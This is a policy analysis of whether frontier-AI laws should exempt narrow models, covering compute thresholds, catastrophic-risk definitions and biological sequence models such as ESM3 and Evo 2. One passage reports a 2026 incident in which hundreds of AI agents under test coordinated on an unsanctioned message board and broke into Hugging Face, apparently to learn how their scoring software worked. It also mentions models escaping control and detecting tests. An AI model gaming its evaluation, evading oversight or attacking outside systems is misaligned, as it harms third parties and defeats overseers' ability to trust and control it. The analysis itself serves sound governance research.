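| AlphaStar (2019) | 1.1 × 10^23 | Barely | 90 times | 900 times |
| GR00T N1.5, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots | 5.8 × 10^23 | Yes | 17 times | 170 times |
| Cosmos, robot version | 1.4 × 10^24 | Yes | 7 times | 70 times |
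| PaLM-SayCan | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes | 4 times | 40 times |

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Such estimates can be rough. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 in its robotics comparison but at 6.4 × 10^25 in its list of large models, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. For most of the narrow models, the gap to 10^26 is far larger than that kind of error.

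Removing the generality test from the California, New York and Illinois laws, or from the EU's presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, would not bring any model in the table under those rules. So the test makes no difference to weather, materials and robotics models now, though it could in the future.

The EU's basic duties, by contrast, have no compute threshold. Of the 26 robot models in Epoch AI's data, nine exceed 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and eight of those use a language model. Any of the eight that can still generate text meets the Commission's indicative criterion, so its provider would have to rely on the exception for models with narrow abilities. Without the Act's generality test, even Aurora's provider would have to supply technical documentation and a summary of the training data, unless a research exemption applied.

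A robotics company can also avoid the duties by building on another company's model. Epoch AI estimates that robot-specific training used about 10^23 of GR00T N1.5's 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 21% of the compute used to train the model before that stage. A company that did the same amount of robot training on another company's model would stay below the Commission's one-third limit for modifications, and the duties would remain with the general model's supplier.

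Robot models could reach the American threshold within a few years. Epoch AI's trend line for the largest ones was at 2.3 × 10^24 in August 2025 and rises about 4.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, the line would reach the threshold of 10^26 in early 2028. The extrapolation is fragile because PaLM-SayCan pulls the line upward and Epoch AI says a shortage of robot data is holding the field back. Kadam and Parsa's parameter counts for late 2026 give no sign that typical models have become much larger since August 2025.

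Weather and materials models both seem a long way from 10^26 FLOP. Aurora's accuracy improved by about 6% for each tenfold increase in size. If that pattern held, a thousandfold increase, to more than a trillion parameters, would reduce its errors by perhaps 17%. Wood and colleagues found only marginal gains when they enlarged an already large UMA-type model, and suspect that the amount of data was the limit. Producing more data would require more of the slow quantum calculations that the model is meant to replace. A company could still decide that a slightly better forecast was worth the money.

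Robotics developers, unlike those in the other two fields, can start from a much larger language model, though few do so at present. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) explains that small vision-language models are already good enough for jobs such as interpreting commands. But the 2026 BEHAVIOR entry sent 14 tasks to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had solved some tasks that the specialised robot model could not. If a company fine-tuned a model as large as Grok 4 to control robots, Epoch AI's method would put the resulting model's training compute above 10^26 operations, even without counting any training on robot data.

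## Whether catastrophic risk requires a general model

Weather, materials and robotics models are unlikely to kill 50 people in a single incident, so a law on catastrophic risk loses little by leaving them out. But the generality test would also leave out a narrow model that could do so, and supporters of the test have to explain why that is acceptable. Their case has four premises:

1. The harms that frontier laws aim to prevent are expert help with weapons that could kill many people, cyberattacks or serious crimes that no person supervises, and a model's escape from human control.
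2. Each of these harms takes competence in many fields.
3. People can foresee a narrow model's dangers and test for them.
4. Existing laws on products and particular industries already cover dangerous narrow models.

If the premise about competence is true, no narrow model can cause these harms, and the last two premises are unnecessary. Otherwise, the case needs both of them, because even a foreseeable danger needs a law that makes somebody act on it.

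### How SB 53 defines catastrophic risk

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a proposal by researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave examples of dangerous capabilities similar to the harms SB 53 listed two years later: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception. It also included highly persuasive disinformation, which California left out.

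Others might find California's list too short. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a recommendation algorithm can threaten democracies just by suggesting hateful content. By their measure, such an algorithm can be specialised, so a narrow system would be causing very large harm. California's legislators could answer that they were dealing with single incidents that kill, injure or destroy property, and that slower harms need different laws.

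The definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger difficulty because it excludes narrow models regardless of the evidence. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a catastrophic risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model", and the incident must involve "a frontier model doing" one of the listed things. Every frontier model has to pass the generality test, so only a general model can create a catastrophic risk under this definition.

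If a narrow model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP designed a toxin that killed 500 people, the deaths would not result from a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53. They would not count as a critical safety incident either, because all four kinds depend on a frontier model. The safety framework that a large developer must publish also concerns only catastrophic risks, so a company that owned a frontier chatbot and a narrow model for breaking into computers would have to cover only the chatbot in its framework.

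SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk involving frontier models, which are general by definition. This is ordinary drafting, since the statute places duties on frontier developers and defines its terms to fit. But it means the definition is not evidence that catastrophic risk requires a general model. The legislature could have defined the risk by deaths and damage alone and then regulated only general models, which would have made it clear that leaving out narrow models was a choice.

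### Whether the harms take many skills

Making a weapon takes many different skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides the development of a biological weapon into tasks. General-purpose AI could help with some of them and specialised biological tools with others. A general model can also help solve problems that arise during the work. In one study the review cites, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

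In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building general AI that outperforms people, Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that a malicious person with enough money could already hire a team of chemists to make new chemical weapons. The difficulty is finding the chemists and persuading them to do something plainly illegal. A general model could do much of the team's work.

Escaping from human control seems to require even broader abilities. A model would probably have to work out who was monitoring it, find other computers to run on and deceive people who looked for it. A chess program has superhuman ability at one task but can't do any of these things. Aguirre argues that the most acute risks arise when a system combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.

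An incident in July 2026 gives the premise some support. AI agents, which are systems that take actions with little human supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR said seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring software worked.

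The intrusion shows that agents built on general models can attack an outside company without anyone asking them to. The models' breadth probably helped, since the agents shared information in writing and reasoned about the test itself. But the intrusion doesn't show that breadth was necessary, because there is no comparison with a narrow hacking model given the same tasks. Part of the attack's scale came from the number of agents, and a developer could run 700 copies of a narrow model too. As far as is publicly known, the damage was also far below California's threshold of $1 billion.

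The premise that catastrophic risk requires a general model looks weakest for cyberattacks. A developer could train a model only to break into computers, by letting it attack thousands of simulated networks and rewarding it whenever it reached a protected file. The model would read a computer's output and reply with commands, but it couldn't do unrelated tasks such as explaining a lease. Aguirre's own account suggests that this could work. He thinks developers could probably train a narrow AI to beat people at nearly any well-defined task, and a break-in is well defined because it either succeeds or fails.

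A supporter of the premise could answer that real networks are messier than simulations, because attackers encounter instructions in ordinary language, unfamiliar software and employees they have to deceive. Aguirre makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which do a nominally narrow job but need extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably. A company would probably start from a general model, as many robotics companies do. Still, large-scale damage doesn't always require much adaptability. The 2017 NotPetya malware contained no AI, yet a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion.

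A catastrophic attack may require many skills without requiring a model that has all of them. Making a nerve agent takes chemistry, engineering, purchasing and secrecy, but an experienced chemist with a well-funded group may already have all of these and lack only a new design, which a narrow model could supply. California's SB 53 requires only that a frontier model "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model doesn't have to supply every skill under that standard either.

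Generality matters most when the user is a novice. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps malicious experts or makes weapons accessible to novices. The more the risk comes from experts, the weaker the premise that catastrophic risk requires a general model.

### General agents that use narrow tools

A general agent can also operate a narrow tool that supplies the dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose agents can now run specialised scientific tools for users who describe what they want in ordinary language. This gives less skilled people access to the tools, although there is little research on how much difference it makes.

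Supporters of the generality test can argue that if novices need the agent to use the tool, a law can put safeguards on the agent. This argument works only if the law covers the agent. An agent built on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could operate the same tool, and neither the agent's model nor the tool would be a frontier model under California law.

SB 53 excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose an agent built on a frontier model runs a publicly available toxin-design program for a user. If the agent chose the program, corrected its settings and picked the most promising result, it probably made a material contribution. If it only passed on the request and returned the answer, the agent's developer could argue that it did not. In either case, the program's developer would have no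 duties under the law.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend building complex systems from specialised parts and giving each part only the access it needs. A model that only needs to process the data it receives should have no access to the internet, the file system or the keyboard. They concede that a part with little access "may still be very dangerous" if other software or a person acts on its output without checking it. For example, if a company automatically sends a language model's replies to emails, an attacker can use the model to spread a malicious program. The danger here comes largely from how the parts are connected, and a law that classifies each model separately could miss it.

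### Foreseeing and testing a narrow model's dangers

The best support for the third premise is that narrow models stay within their field. Aguirre notes that although nobody can predict every move of a top chess program, everyone can predict that it will play only chess. A general model, however, can develop unexpected kinds of abilities. GPT-4 acquired many that its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

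Narrow models are also easier to test. Wang and colleagues write that tests of task-specific systems have an obvious target, a limited range of inputs, and results that other evaluators can reproduce.

No test covers everything a chatbot might do. Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test a foundation model exhaustively, and point out that users find new abilities after release, sometimes just by asking a model to reason step by step. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

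El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that generality also makes a model easier to attack. A general model needs large and varied training data, in which malicious examples are hard to spot. A model that accepts long inputs gives attackers more room to write prompts that get around its restrictions. They also cite evidence that models with more parameters are more vulnerable to corrupted training data and leaks of private information. That evidence concerns size, so it would apply equally to a narrow model with a hundred billion parameters.

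Knowing which field a narrow model will work in is less reassuring when that field is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told a narrow drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. The system identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Bengio and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which a trivial modification made a tool for reducing toxicity increase it instead. The developer of such a tool could overlook the danger even though the tool works only in chemistry.

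A hacking model can act on any computer it can reach, including the one that computes its score. Systems trained with rewards sometimes learn to get a high score without doing the task, and a narrow hacking model could do this by breaking into the scoring software. Its behaviour might then resemble that of OpenAI's agents, even though it could only hack.

Even known dangers can be hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues explain that a study of AI assistance with weapons could breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often measure harmless substitutes, such as how much an AI system helps someone grow low-risk bacteria. Legal barriers also make it hard to find out whether toxins designed with AI would work.

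These obstacles affect general models too, and a general model has more unknown abilities to look for. It is therefore reasonable to think that a narrow model is usually easier to assess than a general model trained with the same compute. This justifies lighter duties for narrow models, but not necessarily an exemption, because a developer that can easily foresee what its model might do can also easily report this to a regulator.

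### Whether other laws cover dangerous narrow models

Anderljung and colleagues explicitly rely on the fourth premise. Their definition of frontier AI excludes narrow models, even those that might be just as dangerous. They reason that the developer of a model that makes compounds more toxic or pathogens more virulent intends the harm, or at least foresees it. In their view, various laws should already cover anyone who deliberately creates such a model, and the developer's state of mind makes liability easier to establish. Where the law does not clearly apply, they call amending it "urgent".

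Existing laws cover many narrow systems. Wang and colleagues list employment, credit, housing and public benefits as fields in which regulators applied their own rules to task-specific AI for years before ChatGPT. Aguirre gives the example of self-driving cars, which are narrow, autonomous and already subject to significant regulation.

In each of these fields, regulators can identify the company that uses or sells the system and tell it what to do. No equivalent of an aviation authority or a medicines regulator oversees software that finds security flaws. US export controls restrict some sales of hacking tools, but no federal agency has to approve such a tool before its developer releases it. Criminal law and liability law apply mostly after somebody has broken into a network, which is late if the damage could exceed $1 billion.

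The argument about the developer's state of mind works best when the developer sets out to build a weapon. A company might instead train a model to find flaws so that software makers can fix them. Its intentions would be good, but Bengio and colleagues note that attackers and defenders use many of the same methods. The company might foresee misuse without breaking any law. If it then published the model's parameters, criminals could use the model too, and a rule about how to use it would not stop them. Anderljung and colleagues make much the same point about frontier models, arguing that criminals and terrorists are harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries.

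They could reply that legislators should write the missing law for each field, perhaps starting with biological design models, the most discussed example of dangerous narrow AI. Rules written for one field might well work better than a general transparency report. Executive Order 14110 had such a rule, a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences, but it ended when the order was revoked. SB 53 leaves narrow models out whether or not legislators write those other laws.

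### Two models with the same dangerous ability

A thought experiment can separate a model's generality from its danger. Suppose two models each took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and each can break into 60 out of 100 well-defended test networks without help. One is a chatbot that can also translate, give legal advice and write songs. The other produces only hacking commands. Their developers publish both models' parameters for anyone to download.

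An attacker could use either the chatbot or the narrow model to shut down a hospital's computers. The chatbot is more dangerous in some respects, because a beginner can ask it what to do next and it may have other harmful abilities that nobody has found. But a skilled criminal group would gain little from its explanations, and someone could add a simple menu to the narrow model for beginners. More testing would reduce the uncertainty about the chatbot's abilities but could not remove it.

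Apart from those differences, a model's generality is no reason to treat its hacking ability differently. If anything, the case for restricting the narrow model is stronger, because doing so would not take away other uses such as translation or songwriting.

Aguirre would treat the two models differently, but less so than his emphasis on generality suggests. He proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless, for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system was narrow. However, he would require developers to report compute above 10^25 FLOP and would cap the total compute behind any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, whether the model is general or narrow. He also writes that an expert virology system should probably face stricter licensing "even if narrow and passive". The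 same reasoning could apply to the hacking model.

The scope of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is harder to apply. The report covers general-purpose AI, which it describes as AI that can do a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. Yet it counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to several tasks in biology. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, without giving a version, as narrow. Under the report's broader approach, a hacking model that could find flaws, write malicious programs and move through networks might also be general-purpose. This scope is not an argument that narrow models are safe, since the report makes no policy recommendations and also discusses the risks of narrower tools.

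*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) defines frontier AI by capability "in general-purpose or specialized domains" and sets no fixed compute threshold. It describes the core of a frontier system as "typically" a foundation model with abilities across many tasks, which leaves room for exceptions.

| Text | Chatbot that can hack | Narrow hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered as a frontier model | Not covered |
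| Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier AI | Not frontier AI; left to existing or amended laws |
| Aguirre | Compute reporting; strict liability if highly autonomous | Compute reporting; can seek exemption from strict liability; perhaps stricter licensing |
| Bengio and colleagues | Within their scope | Within their scope only if people can adapt it to a variety of tasks |
| *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* | Frontier AI | Probably frontier AI, as a leading model in a specialised field |

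### Cause, correlation and convenience

Arguments for the generality test often merge three claims:

- Generality causes the risk, so a narrow model with otherwise similar abilities would be much safer.
- Generality accompanies the risk, because the dangerous models that exist today happen to be general.
- Generality is a convenient place to draw the line, because it spares many harmless models.

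The claim that catastrophic risk depends on generality is strongest for models that escape control, help novices or have abilities that nobody foresaw. It is weaker for cyberattacks and for designing toxic molecules, where a model with a single skill can do much of the damage. Anderljung and colleagues base their case for regulation on unexpected capabilities, the difficulty of making released models safe, and the speed at which models spread. Only the first clearly depends on generality. Two of their five examples of rapid spread are the narrow models StyleGAN, which generates pictures of faces, and AlphaFold 2. Fake social media accounts were using StyleGAN's faces within a year of its release, and other researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2 in about two years.

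The Hugging Face intrusion supports the claim that generality accompanies risk, as does the scarcity of known narrow models above 10^26 FLOP that could cause a catastrophe. But that scarcity is weak evidence about causes, because companies have put most of their compute into general models. If there were 28 general and 2 narrow models above the threshold, and each had a 10% chance of being dangerous regardless of its generality, about three general models would be dangerous on average, and there would be an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that neither narrow model was. The dangerous models would probably all be general, even though generality had not made them dangerous.

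If generality is only correlated with catastrophic risk, a legal test based on generality will become less accurate once companies train more large narrow models, and legislators will need to check for that. A single training run that produces a successful hacking or chemistry model could change the pattern.

Convenience is a reasonable justification for regulating only general models, and it is the closest to Anderljung and colleagues' reason for leaving narrow models to other laws. It doesn't assume that narrow models are safe. A legislature that accepted only this justification could keep the generality test for most models and add a short list of dangerous abilities that would bring any model within the law. The law would then cover the narrow hacking model and still exempt the weather model. A federal review based on capabilities could work in a similar way.

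## Biological models as narrow systems with serious risks

Of the four main texts, only Executive Order 14110 singled out a kind of narrow model for stricter treatment. Whether anything should replace its rule for biological models depends on what these models can do and how much of the work of building a weapon they would make easier.

### What sequence models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. DNA can be written the same way in a four-letter alphabet. A model can learn from these strings much as a language model learns from text, by predicting hidden letters. Evolution has eliminated most proteins that don't work, so a model that predicts the letters well has learned something about which chains do. Researchers can then use it to predict whether changing one letter is likely to damage a protein, or to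 generate a new chain.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* sorts biological sequence models by task. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Other models design proteins, predict what a protein will bind to, or find the stretches of DNA that control genes. Some have no set task and serve as a base for fine-tuning. Epoch AI calls these "general-purpose" sequence models, but not in the legal sense of the term.

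ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a base model of this kind. *ESM3* describes how the company used the model to design a fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. The company made 96 of the model's designs in a laboratory. One was unlike any known protein and glowed, but 50 times more dimly than natural ones. The company then used the model to generate another 96 designs starting from that protein. The best of these was about as bright as a natural one and shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative.

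Evo 2 does similar work with DNA. It has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion base pairs (DNA letters) from more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. Protein models learn only from the protein-coding part of a genome, about 2% in humans, while a genome model learns from all of it. However, *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) found that Evo 2 could not distinguish DNA elements that organise chromosome folding from random controls.

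A chatbot that answers biology questions has learned mostly from what people have written about biology. It can explain a paper, plan an experiment or suggest why a cell culture died. ESM3 can't do these things, but it can propose a working protein that nobody has described.

People worry that chatbots will help novices do what experts can already do. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote in comments to the US government that biological design tools could instead raise the "ceiling" of harm by helping skilled people make something worse than nature has produced. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, draws the same distinction and warns that policies written for chatbots may do little to reduce the risks from these tools.

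### The threshold of 10^23 operations

The order's interim reporting rule covered any model trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, if the training used "primarily biological sequence data". On the more natural reading, the rule applied whether or not the model was general-purpose.

The order gave no reason for the lower threshold, but it may have been chosen to cover the largest biological models. The largest that Epoch AI found soon after the order was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered no biological model. The lower threshold covered xTrimoPGLM-100B, and more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it. However, an American reporting rule could hardly have applied to xTrimoPGLM-100B, because Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company developed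 it.

Other parts of the order suggest that its drafters were worried about the data itself. Section 4.4 commissioned a National Academies study of the risks from generative models trained on biological data and the security implications of the government's pathogen datasets.

The word "primarily" left a gap in the reporting rule. Galactica-120B is a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, partly on protein and gene databases but mostly on other text, so Epoch AI thinks it probably fell outside the rule. A training run of 10^25 FLOP typically uses around ten trillion tokens. Public databases hold roughly seven billion protein sequences, which would come to about two trillion tokens at 280 tokens each, the average in ESM3's training data. A developer could have included all of these sequences in a run of that size without having to report it to the government, because they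 would have made up about a fifth of the training data.

The government lost information more than control when the rule was revoked, because the rule did not restrict what anyone could train or release. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done, but they did not have to do any. Still, under the rule, officials would have learned who held the largest biological models and how well the holders protected them, and no other text compared here would have given them that information about narrow models.

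### ESM3 and Evo 2 under the four laws

ESM3 comes in several sizes, which matters for the law. Hayes, Rao and colleagues' *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company. Anyone can download a version with 1.4 billion parameters, which the developer trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the European Commission's formula, that is:

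6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The smallest ESM3 model, which is downloadable, was trained with about one-fortieth of the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that it exceeds the threshold because they mistakenly attribute the largest model's compute to it. For Evo 2, the same formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Text | ESM3, largest | ESM3, downloadable | Evo 2 | Deciding clause |
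|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU basic duties | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Article 3(63), as the Commission reads it: no language output |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Not covered unless general-purpose | Not covered unless general-purpose | Not covered unless general-purpose | Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models |
| Executive order, section 3(k) | Probably not met | Not met: too few parameters | Probably not met | Broad data; wide range of contexts |
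| Executive order, interim rule | Met | Not met: too little compute | Met, if the order was still in force | 10^23 for biological sequence data |
| California and New York | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | 10^26 threshold; probably also the definition of a foundation model |

The order was therefore the only text that clearly covered either of the large models, and it did not cover the version of ESM3 that is easiest to obtain. Whether the order covered Evo 2 is mostly a theoretical question, because the developers announced the model in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. However, the reporting duty also applied to training in progress.

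ESM3's status is least certain under EU law. Qureshi and colleagues point out that ESM3 fits recital 98's description of a general model, but the Commission's criterion seems to require generating human language, which ESM3 does not do. A provider could also argue that all of ESM3's abilities, like Aurora's, lie within one field.

Annex XIII, on designating models with systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Qureshi and colleagues infer that the legislators had biological risks in mind. That is probably right, but the annex applies only to general-purpose models, so the phrase may refer to a chatbot that can also handle sequences.

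The largest ESM3 model would need about 93 times as much compute to reach the threshold in California and New York, and Evo 2 would need about 45 times as much. A developer that reached the threshold could still argue that a model whose only output is proteins or DNA was not "designed for generality of output". To cover these models, a state legislature would therefore probably have to both lower the threshold and remove the generality test, as the executive order did for biology.

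### What the evaluations found

Few developers of biological models report looking for dangers before release. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) collected 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found that only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment and 2.3% reported testing for risks. Among frontier language models, 95% had some safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the others. Most of the others are probably harmless, and their developers had little reason to add safeguards. But because so few developers report testing, the lack of alarming results is weak evidence of safety. The survey used language models to extract most of its data from publications, although people checked every reported safeguard, and it provides little information about what drug companies develop in private.

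The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left some sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data because they expected a model to perform poorly on kinds of sequences it was not trained on. ESM3's developer compared the downloadable version with one trained on unfiltered data using the same compute. On a measure of how accurately a model predicts the shapes of viral proteins, where 1 is perfect, the filtered model scored 0.56 and the unfiltered model 0.60. The filter reduced this ability only slightly, but it was also meant to reduce others.

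*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined a smaller version of Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters. Researchers at Scale AI, an AI company, measured how well it modelled the excluded kinds of virus and how well it predicted virulence and the effects of mutations, before and after further training. They report that a short, cheap round of fine-tuning restored much of its ability to model the excluded viruses, and that some knowledge had survived the filter. Its predictions of mutation effects remained poor. Their correlation with measured effects was only about 0.2, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, which is too low for anyone to rely on for misuse.

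A fairer way to judge a filter is to ask how much compute someone needs to undo it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026, is designed to measure this by comparing filtered protein models, as they train further, with unfiltered models of the same size. The paper also shows how much the choice of test matters. Of the 1,461 sequences in one of its tests, 926 came from a single family of viruses, so the researchers repeated the analysis without that family. A regulator relying on such tests would need to make the same check.

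### Whether the danger is overstated

Peppin et al. (2025) reviewed the evidence on chatbots and biological tools and concluded that the research was at an early stage and that current models posed no immediate risk. The usual reason for doubting the danger is that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make the agent, keep it stable and avoid being caught, and a designed sequence helps with none of these. Even a professional team with a good laboratory needed two rounds of 96 designs to get a harmless fluorescent protein to glow properly, and it could find out which designs worked only by making them.

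Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool doesn't have to solve every problem to matter. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and acknowledge that they did not test them. The argument depends on multiplying the chances of success at each step. If a group has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step, its chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance at four steps to 75%, the total becomes 0.5^3 × 0.75^4, or about 4%, five times as high.

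The same arithmetic also supports the sceptics. If laboratory work is one of the three steps the tool doesn't help with, and a novice has one chance in a thousand of managing it, the tool raises the overall chance of success fivefold, from about one in 64,000 to one in 13,000, but success remains very unlikely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who the attacker is. The need for laboratory skill is a good reason to worry less about novices with a protein model, but a much weaker reason to worry less about a well-equipped group of experts, who concern GovAI and SecureBio.

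Two developments could weaken the sceptics' case. First, language-model agents can now run scientific software. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that they may help people remove the safeguards from downloadable biological models, and may speed up a sophisticated group's search for designs if they are connected to automated laboratories. The evidence for this is thin. RAND has tested whether agents can choose and operate suitable biological tools, including ESM3, but describes the operating tests as "toy tasks". Second, capabilities may improve unnoticed. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than hacking ability, for which experts had agreed milestones to watch for.

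On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right about amateurs using today's sequence models. There is much less evidence about experts, because few researchers have tested what a skilled team could do with these models.

### A lower threshold

The obvious proposal is to bring back something like the order's rule. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) recommended starting with models trained with very large compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large amounts of biological sequence or structure data, and models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible. No publicly known model is in the first group, and neither ESM3 nor Evo 2 comes close to 10^26 operations. The second group depends on the kind of data used, so it could include quite a small model.

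There are good reasons to doubt that compute is the right measure for biological models. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train them had been growing eight to ten times a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would have grown from 6 × 10^23 operations in mid-2023 to 10^26 by about the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* shows that growth had already slowed after 2021, and the largest runs in its 2026 survey were still around 10^24. Epoch AI now thinks that the supply of good data limits these models more than compute does. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes the gains from scale as modest or inconsistent. EvolutionaryScale disagrees, reporting that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems, but this is a developer's account of one family of models.

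A compute threshold would also single out the wrong models. Epoch AI finds that the leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the leading specialised models, such as AlphaFold, but there is no reason to think they are ten times as dangerous. About one in five models in the 2026 survey is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, so a developer can make a new biological model with very little compute. A threshold of 10^23 operations would therefore be a poor way to find the most dangerous models, though it would identify the handful of leading base models reasonably well.

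### Controls on data and DNA

If data are the bottleneck, a government could control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The next covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The levels above it require progressively tighter security. This approach needs no generality test or compute threshold because it applies before anyone trains a model.

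Controls on data also have limits. A government can't recall data that are already public, so controls would mostly affect new data. They work only if models get dangerous abilities from dangerous data. A model may learn about a restricted virus from unrestricted relatives because they share ancestors, and the tests on Evo 2 suggest that this happens to some extent. If so, controls limited to the most dangerous pathogens would achieve little, while controls that covered all their relatives would burden much ordinary research.

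Screening of DNA orders happens later in the process. Most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Section 4.4 of the executive order required the government to write a screening framework, and required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from companies that followed it. The revocation of the order withdrew both requirements.

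Screening works the same way whether the design came from ESM3, a chatbot or a textbook, and it adds an obstacle at the stage that sceptics consider hardest. But CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against a list will probably miss AI-generated sequences that don't resemble anything on it. The main US list has only 63 regulated agents and toxins. Checking customers would help, since it can identify suspicious buyers whatever the sequence looks like.

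These measures cover different weaknesses, so they work better together. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends several layers of protection, with duties that grow with a model's capabilities. It also gives another reason not to rely on the developer alone. The techniques that make chatbots refuse harmful requests transfer poorly to biological models, because a protein model receives no explanation of what its user wants.

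### What legislators have done since

None of the American state laws and federal bills described above restores a separate threshold for biological models, and the FRONTIER Act would not let regulators restore one either.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies for the EU. The Commission could read "generality" in Article 3(63) broadly enough to include ESM3 and then designate it as having systemic risk, or it could remove the language condition from its guidelines. Legislators could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls or the Biotech Act that the Commission proposed in 2025. They prefer the first remedy, combined with new guidelines, because it is quick.

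Reading "generality" more broadly would be faster than amending Article 51, but a reading broad enough to cover ESM3 might also cover Aurora, which forecasts weather, waves and pollution. Even without the language condition, the downloadable version of ESM3 would not meet the Commission's criterion, because its training compute is too low. Amending Article 51 would let the Commission act on a protein model because it is dangerous, without first having to argue that it is general.

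## Who applies the test, in what order, and with what errors

A regulator can act on a dangerous protein model only if it knows the model exists. Under the laws now in force, the company that trained a model is the first to judge whether it is general. If the company decides it isn't, it may never have to disclose the model.

### Self-classification in the EU

Companies apply the European Commission's indicative criterion, and its exception for narrow models, to their own models. The guidelines do not describe a form for reporting that a model is narrow or a way to request a ruling.

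If a system belonged to a category on the high-risk list but its provider thought it posed no high risk, Article 6(4) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required the provider to document its reasons and register the system. The chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent requirement. A company could therefore have to register a simple tool for sorting job applications but not a protein model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

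The duty to notify the Commission above 10^25 FLOP doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only to general-purpose models. The provider of the hypothetical weather model used 20 times that much compute, but it doesn't have to notify the Commission if the model isn't general-purpose.

A provider that wrongly considers its model narrow risks a fine. The duties for models with systemic risk start when the model meets the legal condition, even if nobody outside the company knows that it does. If the provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

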